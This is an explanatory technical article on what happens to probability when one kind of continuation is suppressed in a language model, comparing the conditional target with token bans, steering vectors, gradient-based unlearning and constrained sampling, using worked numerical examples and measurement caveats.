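# Removing one kind of continuation from a language model's output, and where its probability goes

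## Continuations, categories and what removal should do

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The user's message is part of the text, and the reply is one continuation, usually drawn at random according to the probabilities. Many continuations have something in common, such as the sort of activity they recommend, the conclusion they reach or a pet phrase they use. Developers sometimes want to remove one such kind of continuation and leave everything else unchanged. But probabilities always sum to one, so the probability taken from the unwanted kind goes to other continuations, and it is not obvious in advance which ones.

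The reason for removing a kind of continuation may be fairly trivial, such as a verbal tic. If a chatbot keeps mentioning goblins in answers about tax returns, its users would like the same answers without the goblins. Biased associations are more serious. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, collected 201 very short love stories about a nurse from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three other language models scored the stories on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.726 for "the nurse is female" and 0.017 for "the nurse is male". The unwanted kind may also be a mistaken line of reasoning, as when a model starts most of its attempts at a maths problem with a method that cannot work.

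### From scores to whole texts

A model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

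where zᵢ is the logit of token i. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a worked case with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", and softmax gives 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. Because all three share one denominator, lowering the logit of "cat" raises the probability of "ball" and "car" even though nobody has touched their logits. Push "cat" down to nothing and the other two end up at 0.711 and 0.289, in the same ratio to each other as before.

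The program then draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. In a running example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and, after "all", gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability of getting "all the" is the product, about 0.34. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, each given the text before it, including a special token that marks the end. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a language model in this way, as a probability distribution over all finite strings.

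There are far too many possible continuations to list. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations just 20 tokens long. Most of them are gibberish with a minute probability each. But *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, points out that unlikely tokens together come up often enough to make text incoherent.

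The usual way to adjust these probabilities is to divide all the logits by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. In the three-word example, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.66 to 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.50 at a temperature of 2. Any probability quoted for a continuation therefore applies only at a particular temperature.

### Categories and their mass

A continuation category is a set of possible continuations that share a topic, plan, conclusion or wording, such as "answers that mention a goblin". Its category mass is the total probability the model gives to those continuations after a particular prompt.

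*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a clinical example that shows why a category's total probability matters more than the probabilities of its individual phrases. The phrases "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" express the same assessment of a patient. One prompt gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15. A second prompt, with the same information in different words, gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The category mass is 0.60 both times. Someone who tracked only "urgent review" would correctly report that it had lost more than half its probability, but might wrongly conclude that the model had become less likely to call the case urgent.

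Drawing the boundary of a category takes judgement. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups answers by meaning, using an automatic test of whether two answers are equivalent. The test sometimes matches pairs that are not quite equivalent, so there is strictly no unique set of groups, though the paper reports that this causes little trouble in practice. Rios-Sialer avoids sharp boundaries by scoring each text between 0 and 1 for how far it shows a trait, and replaces category mass with the average score, weighted by probability. Either quantity usually has to be estimated by sampling continuations and scoring them, because 10⁹³ terms are too many to add up.

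### The weekend example

Suppose someone asks a model what to do at the weekend, and its answers fall into four categories. Outdoor plans have a probability of 0.50, staying home 0.30, travel 0.15 and other plans 0.05. The developer wants the model to stop suggesting outdoor plans.

One natural result, the conditional target, is the model's original distribution with outdoor plans removed and the other probabilities scaled up in proportion. The three remaining categories had a total probability of 0.50, so each one doubles, to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Staying home remains twice as likely as travel. The table compares this result with two others in which outdoor plans also fall to zero.

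| Category | Original | Conditional target | Freed mass all goes to "home" | Freed mass all goes to broken text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor plans | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Staying home | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Travel | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Other plans | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Broken text | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.50 |

All three interventions eliminate outdoor plans, but after one of them the model tells people to stay home four times in five, and after another it produces garbage half the time. A test that only counted outdoor plans would miss these differences, so suppression and redistribution need to be measured separately. Suppression is the fall in the unwanted category's probability, here from 0.50 to zero. Redistribution is how the remaining continuations share that probability, and it differs between the columns.

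The table does not show side effects, because it covers a single prompt. A side effect is a change in output on prompts where outdoor plans were never likely, such as a request for a soup recipe, or an unintended change in a property such as the length or politeness of the answers.

Redistribution and side effects can be hard to distinguish. Rios-Sialer also had the model continue stories from the words "At the altar, the nurse and". Adding "his partner" to the opening raised the male-nurse score from 0.023 to 0.867, as expected. It also raised the score for a same-sex couple from 0.033 to 0.199, though the added words leave the partner's sex open. A developer who only wanted more male nurses might call the second rise a side effect. But if same-sex couples are already more common in the model's stories about male nurses, scaling up those stories makes such couples more common overall, and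 the conditional target would show the same rise.

The conditional target defines "everything else left as it was" in a way that can be checked against numbers, but it will not always be what the developer wants. For the nurse stories, the sensible aim is to make the common kind rarer without eliminating it. The same arithmetic covers that case. Halving outdoor plans to 0.25 and scaling the others up in proportion gives 0.45, 0.225 and 0.075. Proportional scaling works less well for mistaken reasoning. If the second most likely method is also wrong, scaling makes that mistake more common, when the developer wanted the right answer.

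In *(G)I-DLE*, Lee (2025) states the rule for a single token: a banned token gets zero probability, and every permitted token gets its old probability divided by the total for all permitted tokens. The rule also applies to whole texts. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) uses it to restrict a model to texts split into tokens in the standard way, and warns that conditioning on whole texts may greatly change the probabilities at individual steps.

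To put a number on how far an intervention has moved a model, researchers often use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new distribution Q and an original P it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)]

with the sum running over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two are equal. With natural logarithms, and with each weekend category as one outcome, the conditional target lies 0.69 from the original. A short proof shows that no distribution without outdoor plans can lie closer. Sending everything to "home" gives 0.78, and sending everything to broken text gives about 3.1 if broken text started with one chance in a thousand. The gap between 0.69 and 0.78 is small for a change that any user would notice, so a KL figure on its own is weak evidence about where the probability went.

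Perplexity is the common measure of how broken a text is. It is e raised to the power of the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives each token. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Garbled text scores much higher. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses perplexity to score the fluency of altered film reviews, with a separate model supplying the probabilities. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good writing, since a text that keeps repeating one sentence can also have a very low score.

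### Where to intervene

A developer who wants to remove the outdoor plans can intervene in four places. The simplest is the prompt, where the developer can add "do not suggest outdoor activities". Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes only the context and the calculations that follow from it, not the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

The developer can also change how tokens are chosen. A token ban sets the probability of specified tokens to zero at every step and rescales the others. It blocks exactly those tokens, but the model can still express the same plan in other words. For example, a model that cannot write "hike" may still propose a long walk in the hills.

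Changing the activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, intervenes inside the model without retraining it. Further training can instead change the model's weights, and the change is then present for every prompt, including unrelated ones. Turner and colleagues mention that naive versions of such training have known side effects on overall performance.

### Activations and steering vectors

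Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each performing one round of calculation. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. Every token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers that can be tens of thousands long in large models. From these vectors, the layers compute intermediate results called activations, which differ for each text even though the model's weights stay the same.

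*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, the main channel between layers. At each token position, the stream holds the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes this sum as input and adds its output to it. That output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model computes the logits by comparing the sum at the final position with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary.

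This makes it possible to add something by hand. A steering vector is a direction in the activations that a researcher adds or subtracts while the model runs, in order to change its output. In the simplest recipe, from Turner and colleagues, it is the activations for the prompt "Love" minus those for the prompt "Hate". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with hundreds, to average out the noise. Both prompts in a pair held the same multiple-choice question. One ended with the letter of the answer that showed a certain behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other ended with the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector v is the average difference in activations at that letter, and it enters the residual stream at a chosen layer as

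h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the output towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away. Strengths from different papers are hard to compare, because vectors differ in length. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) deals with this by scaling every vector to length one, so that α alone sets the size of the push.

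The vector depends on which examples go into the average. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets of prompts often differ in length, grammar or format as well as in the concept, and the vector may pick up those differences instead. When no matched opposites exist, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes the common workaround of subtracting the average over the whole dataset.

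The choice also affects where the removed probability goes. If the weekend developer builds a vector from outdoor prompts minus stay-at-home prompts, subtracting it amounts to adding "home", and the lopsided column of the table becomes a likely result. Even a well-chosen vector doesn't guarantee proportional sharing. Every logit is computed from the same running total, so changing that total will generally shift the scores for travel and soup recipes as well as those for hiking. Using a larger multiplier doesn't solve this. When Panickssery and colleagues tried larger multipliers, the quality of the open-ended text fell, as judged by both human readers and the model they used as a grader, and they kept to a limited range.

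## What probability theory predicts

The prompt is the only one of the four places to intervene that has no simple rule for where the probability goes. An added instruction changes the calculation from the first layer onwards, and nobody can work out the result on paper. For token bans, steering vectors and training, a few lines of algebra show where the freed probability goes, at least in simplified models. The resulting distribution matches the conditional target only in special cases.

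### The closest distribution without the category

Let p(y) be the model's original probability for a continuation y, C the unwanted category and p(C) its category mass. The conditional target gives nothing to C, and gives every other continuation

r(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(C))

No distribution without C lies closer to the original in KL divergence. To prove it, take any distribution q that gives C no probability. Outside C, p(y) equals (1 − p(C)) · r(y), and putting that into the definition of KL divergence gives

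KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖r) − log(1 − p(C))

The last term is the same for every q. KL(q‖r) is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals r. So r is the distribution closest to the original, at a distance of −log(1 − p(C)). Lee states this result, without proof, for a set of banned tokens at a single step.

The formula makes KL figures easier to interpret. Removing outdoor plans from the weekend answers gives a KL divergence of at least −log 0.5 = 0.69. Moving all their probability to "home" gave 0.78, and the extra 0.09 is the divergence between that outcome and the conditional target. A researcher who knows the category's original probability and knows that the category is completely gone can subtract the minimum to measure the redistribution alone. The minimum is about 0.01 for a category with 1% of the probability, 2.3 for one with 90% and 4.6 for one with 99%.

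A similar argument applies when a developer only wants to make the category rarer. The closest distribution then multiplies the probability of every continuation in C by one constant and that of every other continuation by another. Halving the probability of outdoor plans this way moves the distribution 0.13 from the original, less than a fifth as far as removing them does.

Which outcome is "closest" to the original depends on the measure. Total variation distance, another common choice, is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and it is exactly 0.5 for all three outcomes in the weekend table, including the one with 50% broken text. KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p‖q), is infinite for all three, because q gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p. A better reason to care about the conditional target is that it describes a familiar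 procedure. If someone ran the unmodified model many times and threw away every answer with an outdoor plan, the remaining answers would have exactly these proportions.

The usual way to ban a token is to set its logit to minus infinity. The softmax then divides each permitted token's original probability by the total probability of the permitted tokens. Lee claims that this distorts the remaining probabilities and that the KL approach avoids the distortion, but the paper's formulas for the two methods are identical. The small differences in their test scores must therefore come from something other than the mathematics.

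### Near-synonyms survive too

The conditional target keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two remaining continuations. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the same property as an axiom of human choice, under which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available.

Economists have a standard objection to Luce's axiom. Suppose half of all commuters drive, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus that differs only in colour. If the company cancels the red bus, the axiom predicts that two thirds of commuters will drive and one third will take the blue bus. In reality, nearly everyone from the red bus would switch to the blue one, so the share who drive would stay close to half. The axiom doesn't account for people's tendency to replace an option with a similar one.

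The conditional target also doesn't account for similarity in meaning. Suppose the 0.50 for outdoor plans consists of 0.40 for answers with the word "hike" and 0.10 for answers that propose a long walk in the hills. If the developer removes only the first group, a model that follows the rule perfectly will propose the long walk more often. Its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.17, in the same proportion as every other remaining answer.

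Whether the near-synonyms then have too much or too little probability depends on the developer's aim. A developer who wanted to stop outdoor suggestions should define the category more broadly, so that the near-synonyms are removed too. If the aim was only to remove a word, the near-synonyms should receive nearly all of the freed probability, as the blue bus does, but proportional scaling can't do this. For example, if the chatbot mentions goblins mostly in playful answers, the conditional target makes playful answers rarer, even though users only wanted the same answers with a different word.

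### Banning tokens one step at a time

If the output is a single token, a token ban produces exactly the conditional target. For longer texts, the result can differ greatly from that target, because some openings lead to banned text far more often than others.

Suppose a text can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.9 and leads to banned text 99% of the time. Opening B has a probability of 0.1 and never leads to banned text. The ban leaves A's probability unchanged because A has a permitted continuation. It applies only at the next step, where it removes 99% of the probability and multiplies the remaining 1% by 100.

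| Text | Original | Conditional target | Token-by-token ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then banned text | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then permitted text | 0.009 | 0.083 | 0.900 |
| B | 0.100 | 0.917 | 0.100 |

Under exact conditioning, 8% of the texts open with A. Under the ban, 90% still do, and all of those texts end in a way that used to occur in fewer than one text in a hundred. The ban's KL divergence from the original distribution is 4.1, while the minimum possible is 2.2.

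Li, Li and Li (2025) report a real case from programming in *AdapTrack*. A user of version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants the rank of a matrix. The model's most likely completion is `matrix_rank`, at 57.44%, but the library no longer has a function of that name. The correct function, `linalg.matrix_rank`, has 19.21%, and `matrix_power`, which does a different job, has 0.20%. Banning non-existent functions token by token raises `matrix_power` to 57.70% and leaves the correct function at 20.12%. The opening "matrix" is still allowed because `matrix_power` begins with it, and about 60% of the outputs start that way. After "matrix", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the ban removes it, so most of the branch's probability goes to "power". Exact conditioning would have kept the correct function 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`.

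Let Zᵢ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step i. Exact conditioning divides the probability of every surviving text by the same number, 1 − p(C). A token-by-token ban divides it by the product Z₁Z₂…Zₙ, which differs from text to text. The texts that gain the most are those that pass through steps with a very small Zᵢ, where banned tokens had nearly all the probability. This is like the bus problem with the blue bus getting all the removed probability, except that the favoured texts share an opening with the banned ones and need not resemble them in meaning.

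In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) measured the distortion in an artificial model that generates three-token texts from three equally likely tokens, A, B and C. In one test, they banned every text that starts with A except AAC, which leaves 19 texts. Each should have a probability of 1/19, or about 5%, but the token-by-token ban gives AAC a probability of 1/3, the original total for all texts starting with A. In 10,000 samples, the KL divergence from the correct distribution was 0.38, compared with about 0.001 from sampling noise alone. When they banned only AAA, it was 0.0075, so banning a single rare text causes little distortion.

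### Drawing from the exact distribution

A program would have to look ahead to hit the conditional target one token at a time. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct rule, which comes from earlier work by Park and colleagues. The program multiplies each candidate token's probability by c, the chance that a text continuing from there will end up permitted, and then rescales. In the A/B example, c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B, so the weights are 0.9 × 0.01 for A and 0.1 × 1 for B, which gives A the correct 8%. A token ban in effect sets c to 1 whenever any permitted continuation exists, however unlikely.

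Computing c is hard because it requires summing over every possible continuation of every candidate token at every step. A general category offers no shortcut, particularly if a judge has to read the finished text to tell whether it belongs. Exact conditioning by direct calculation is therefore infeasible except in special cases.

Rejection sampling avoids the calculation. A program draws a complete text from the unmodified model, discards it if it belongs to C, and repeats until it draws one outside C. For a text y outside C, the probability of ending with y is p(y) on the first draw, p(C)·p(y) on the second, p(C)²·p(y) on the third, and so on. These sum to p(y)/(1 − p(C)), the target conditional probability.

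The program takes longer as p(C) rises. It needs 1/(1 − p(C)) draws on average, which is two for the weekend answers, about nine for the A/B example and a hundred for a category with 99% of the probability. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) connect this number to KL divergence in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. The smallest possible divergence is −log(1 − p(C)), so the expected number of draws is e raised to that power.

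Doubling the number of attempts is quite manageable when removing one common topic from short answers. Long texts and strict formats need many more attempts. Melcer and colleagues consider an error that can occur at any token with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1%, an error-free text of 500 tokens takes about 150 attempts on average, and one of 1,000 tokens about 23,000. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for test scripts for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 outputs followed the required grammar.

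Several methods try to approximate the exact distribution with less computation. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, from Lipkin and colleagues, works on single tokens. It draws a token and checks it against the rule. If the token breaks the rule, the program removes it and draws again from the rest. This gives the same distribution as an ordinary ban but typically takes only two or three tests, instead of one for every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000.

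The program then goes on drawing until it finds a permitted token a second time, and uses the number of failures to estimate Z. If ψ is the total original probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and n is the number of failures in both rounds together, the estimate is

Ẑ = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

On average, Ẑ equals the true Z. The program writes several drafts in parallel and uses Ẑ to weight them, multiplying each draft's weight by Ẑ at every step. It regularly copies heavy drafts and drops light ones, a technique known as sequential Monte Carlo. Suppose nine of ten drafts open with A and one with B. After the second step, each A draft has a weight of about 0.01 and the B draft a weight of 1. Picking a draft at random in proportion to weight then gives A about 8% of the time, as it should.

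This only works if at least one draft opens with B. With ten drafts, there is a 35% chance that none does, and averaged over all cases the final text opens with A about 39% of the time. With a hundred drafts, the final text opens with A about 9% of the time. The method is therefore exact only in the limit of many drafts.

Lipkin and colleagues used five drafts. On a task that asked for documents in a set format, 68% of the unmodified model's outputs were valid, compared with 78% with an ordinary ban and 90% with the weighted drafts. The time per document rose from 3.8 to 10.5 seconds. On two other tasks, which involved molecules and text patterns, the weights made no clear difference to the scores. The test at each step of those tasks allowed a token only if some valid text could follow it. This prevents dead ends, but the A/B example passes the same test and its distribution is still badly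 distorted, so the similar scores are poor evidence of an undistorted distribution.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a single text. The program starts with a permitted text from an ordinary token-by-token ban. It picks a position, keeps everything before it and rewrites the rest, again under the ban. It then replaces the old text w with the new text w′ with probability

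min{1, [P(w′) · g(w | w′)] / [P(w) · g(w′ | w)]}

where P is the unmodified model's probability and g(w′ | w) is the chance of proposing w′ from w. Because only the ratio of P(w′) to P(w) matters, the unknown total 1 − p(C) cancels out. In the long run the chain visits each permitted text in proportion to its original probability.

The A/B example shows how fast this method works when the program rewrites the whole text at each revision. If the current text opens with A, the program proposes B one time in ten and always accepts it. If the text opens with B, the program proposes A nine times in ten but accepts only 1% of those proposals. The share of texts that open with A falls from 90% to 34% after ten revisions and to 8.5% after fifty. Fifty revisions is a lot for a two-step text when plain rejection sampling needs nine draws on average. The method is more useful when permitted texts are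 extremely rare, as with the SQLite scripts.

Li and colleagues chose to backtrack. When their program detects that "rank" is illegal after "matrix", it corrects the probability of "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps the opening with a probability of 0.91%, the ratio of those two numbers, and otherwise goes back and picks another. They prove that this matches the model's own distribution, given what the program has detected so far about which texts are legal.

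### Steering reweights every token

A steering vector acts on the activations, and its effect on the probabilities follows from the way the model computes logits. Leave aside for the moment any layers that come after the intervention. The logit of token z is then the dot product of the activation h with a stored vector w(z). Replacing h with h + αv adds α times the dot product of w(z) and v to that logit. Call this dot product M(z), the alignment of the token with the steering vector. Because softmax raises e to the power of each logit, the new probability is

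q(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Every token gets its own multiplier. Two survivors keep their ratio only if they have the same alignment.

Suppose a model chooses between "hike", "read" and "fly" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the words' alignments with the vector are 2, 0 and −1. A developer subtracts the vector to remove "hike".

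| Steering strength α | "hike" | "read" | "fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| −0.5 | 0.226 | 0.369 | 0.405 |
| −1 | 0.074 | 0.329 | 0.597 |
| −2 | 0.005 | 0.168 | 0.827 |
| −3 | 0.000 | 0.069 | 0.930 |
| Conditional target | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |

By α = −1, "hike" has almost no probability left, but "fly" has gone from the least likely of the three to the most likely. Stronger steering makes this worse by raising the probability of "fly" further. "Read" first gains probability and then loses it, although the developer never wanted to suppress it.

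Of all distributions with the same average alignment, the exponential rule gives the one closest to the original in KL divergence. But removing a category is a different goal from lowering the average alignment, which shifts probability toward tokens far from "hike". The two goals coincide if the vector aligns equally with every unwanted token and all other tokens share a single lower alignment, in which case strong negative steering approaches the conditional target.

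The rule also applies separately at each step, and the total to divide by depends on the opening. Steering over a whole text can therefore go wrong in the same way as a token-by-token ban, in addition to having uneven multipliers.

### What the steering-strength theorems add

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the consequences for a simplified language model and then checked them on eleven real ones. In the simplified model each context has its own freely chosen activation vector, and a single linear step turns that vector into logits. Three further assumptions keep the algebra manageable:

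- Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts.
- A context contains tokens from one concept only. A given token has one fixed probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after all others.
- Training was perfect, so the model reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly.

The paper concedes that the single-concept contexts are unrealistic and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to neat sets of tokens.

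The steering vector is again a difference of averages, here between "positive" contexts that show the concept and "negative" ones that do not. Because everything is linear, the alignment M(z) is the average log probability of token z after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. M(z) is above zero for every token of the concept and zero or below for every other token.

This makes it possible to calculate how much the choice of negative contexts matters. Treat the four weekend categories as single tokens, and suppose a context that matches a category makes its token ten times as likely. If all the negative contexts are about staying home, applying the vector at α = −1 divides the probability of "outdoor" by ten, multiplies that of "home" by ten and leaves the other two alone. After normalization, staying home has 92% of the probability. If the negative contexts come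 equally from home, travel and other plans, all three get the same multiplier, and the result is 57% for home, 29% for travel, 10% for other plans and 4% for outdoor plans. That is close to the conditional target of 60, 30 and 10. A developer using a steering vector can therefore bring the redistribution closer to the target by drawing negative examples from every category that should remain, though real tokens won't all respond by the same factor.

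The theorem on single tokens explains the rise and fall of "read". If M̄(α) is the average alignment over the steered distribution, the rate at which a token's probability changes with α is

q(z) · [M(z) − M̄(α)]

A token gains probability as long as its alignment exceeds the average. The average increases with α and eventually exceeds the alignment of nearly every token, so most tokens' probabilities rise to a single peak and then decline. Only the tokens with the highest alignment keep rising, and only those with the lowest keep falling. Under negative steering, the tokens with the lowest alignment hold all the probability in the limit. If several tie for lowest, they share it in proportion to their original probabilities. In the table, the probability of "fly" approaches 1. Strong negative steering therefore approaches the original distribution conditioned on the tokens *furthest* from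 the concept, which may be a tiny part of what the developer wanted to keep.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then add up the probabilities of a concept's tokens. In their model, the probability of the steered concept always rises with α along an S-shaped curve, so making α more negative always suppresses it, as intended. Negative steering raises the probability of any other concept whose tokens all have lower alignment than the rest of the vocabulary. If a concept contains no token of extreme alignment, its probability goes to zero at both extremes of α. For this last case, the paper's formula gives a change equal to minus the entire original probability, although its commentary describes a return to the unsteered value.

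The third theorem concerns cross-entropy, which is the natural logarithm of the model's perplexity on a body of text. For small α the cross-entropy rises by

½ · α² · (the variance of M)

averaged over contexts. There is no term in α alone. In the three-token example a strength of −0.1 costs only 0.008 and already brings "hike" down from 0.50 to 0.44. A strength of −1 costs 0.71. Gentle steering is therefore cheap for the amount of suppression it buys. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. In the theory this is more or less built in, since any change to a model that fits its data perfectly has to make the fit worse.

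Unlike the simplified model, real transformers normalise the activation, rescaling it to a standard size, before computing the logits. If the added steering vector is very large, normalisation shrinks the rest of the activation to almost nothing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the logits then approach fixed values that depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. With strong enough negative steering, the question about the weekend and the request for a soup recipe get the same next-token probabilities. The unwanted token's probability need not reach zero, because the limiting logits are finite.

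The eleven models ranged from a one-layer model with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them towards and away from twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics. They usually built each steering vector from 500 texts that showed the concept and 500 that did not.

Most of the plotted tokens did rise and then fall in probability, while a few kept rising. At a strength of 200, the leading tokens were mostly related to the concept, and at −200 none of the plotted ones were. Fewer of the leading tokens were related to the concept when the vector was added at an early layer. The plots show the tokens that were most likely at the extreme strength, so their gains are unsurprising. The peak at intermediate strengths is more informative. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was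 U-shaped around zero strength and flattened out at large strengths.

The S-curve prediction was less accurate for whole concepts. For 12 prompts, the team sampled 32 continuations at each strength and used another language model to judge whether the concept was present. The appendix describes the prediction as "more often true than false". At some strengths, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text became incoherent. In other cases, the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judging prompt removed much of the irregularity.

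These checks support the theory in broad outline, but none of them compares the probabilities of the remaining continuations with the conditional target. They therefore don't show how unevenly probability is redistributed in a real model at the moderate strengths a developer would use.

### Training against a response

Ordinary training raises the log probability of a desired response by small steps. To train against an unwanted response k, a developer can reverse the sign and lower log p(k). The effect on the other responses follows from the softmax. The derivative of log p(k) with respect to the logit zᵢ is

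1 − p(k) if i = k, and −p(i) otherwise

A step of size η moves every logit against this derivative, so the unwanted logit falls by η(1 − p(k)) and every other logit rises by η·p(i). The other logits rise because all the probabilities share a denominator, and increasing it makes the unwanted response less likely. Raising the logit of a competitor that is already likely adds the most to the denominator.

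A likely survivor therefore gains more than an unlikely one. One step multiplies the ratio of survivor i's probability to survivor j's by exp(η·(p(i) − p(j))). The next step starts from these more unequal probabilities, so it changes the ratio in the same direction by a larger factor. The table follows the weekend example with η = 1, treating each category as one response.

| Steps | Outdoor plans | Staying home | Travel | Other plans |
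|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.749 | 0.169 | 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.932 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| Conditional target | 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

After one step, the result is still fairly close to proportional sharing. After five steps, outdoor plans and most travel plans have disappeared from the output. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this the squeezing effect and attributes it to applying gradient ascent (the reversed training step) incorrectly.

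The effect is more surprising when the unwanted response was unlikely to begin with. For example, if four responses have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the model is trained against the last, one step removes less than 0.01 from that response but adds 0.08 to the most likely one, nearly all of it from the middle two. After five steps, the most likely response has a probability of 0.97. The step size does not shrink as the unwanted response disappears, because 1 − p(k) approaches 1. Once that response is gone, further training only makes the most likely response more likely.

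Lowering only the unwanted logit, z(k), would avoid the squeezing, which comes entirely from changes to the other logits. If z(k) falls and the other logits stay fixed, the other probabilities keep their ratios, and the distribution approaches the conditional target as z(k) goes to minus infinity. A token ban has this effect at a single step.

When training penalizes a whole unwanted response, it lowers the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If the response contains "go for a hike", training lowers the probability of "hike" after "go for a" and raises the probability of whatever else was likely there. That may well be the near-synonym "walk", even though the developer may have wanted to remove both.

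The derivation assumes that training can set each logit independently. In a real network, training changes weights, and the same weights produce the logits for every prompt. Ren breaks the influence of one training example on another into three factors: the gap between the model's prediction and the training signal, a normalisation term from the softmax, and the similarity of the two examples as the network represents them. The first factor drives the update, and the other two determine how it affects other examples. Training on a prompt about weekend plans will strongly affect the logits for a prompt about holidays. How much it affects those for the soup recipe depends on the similarities inside the particular network, which can't be calculated from the softmax formula.

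## How removal and redistribution are measured

The simplest way to estimate a category's mass is to draw many answers to the same prompt, sort them into categories and count them. Researchers call this resampling, and some also apply it to half-written chains of reasoning. It works for any category that someone can recognise in a finished text, but estimating rare categories takes many answers.

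### Counting answers

If the true mass is p and there are n independent answers, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a probability mass of 5%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 100 answers and 0.7 points with 1,000. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so an estimate from 100 answers could easily be anywhere from 1% to 9%. With 1,000 answers, the range is 3.6% to 6.4%.

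Comparing two estimates is even harder. Suppose an intervention halves the mass from 5% to 2.5%. With 100 answers before and 100 after, the fall of 2.5 points is smaller than its standard error of 2.7 points. With 1,000 answers before and 1,000 after, the standard error is 0.85 points, and the fall is fairly clear. Finding no unwanted answers in a sample of 100 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because that result is compatible with a true mass of up to 3%.

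A few dozen sampled answers are enough to show a concept dominating the output, but too few to track the probability of a rare one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues estimated concept probabilities by sampling and found that the estimates matched their theory better once the concept's tokens were fairly likely.

The formula covers only the sampling error on one prompt. A thousand answers to "What should I do this weekend?" give a precise estimate of the probability masses for that wording, but the estimate may be inaccurate for "Any ideas for Saturday?"

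Researchers also have to sort the answers, and when there are thousands, they usually have another language model, the judge, do it. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers and misses 10% of the unwanted ones. If the true mass of the unwanted category is 5%, the judge flags 9.25% of all answers. After an intervention that removes the category completely, the judge still flags 5%. The researchers would report that the intervention removed less than half of the category. Drawing more answers would make that figure more precise but would not correct the judge's errors.

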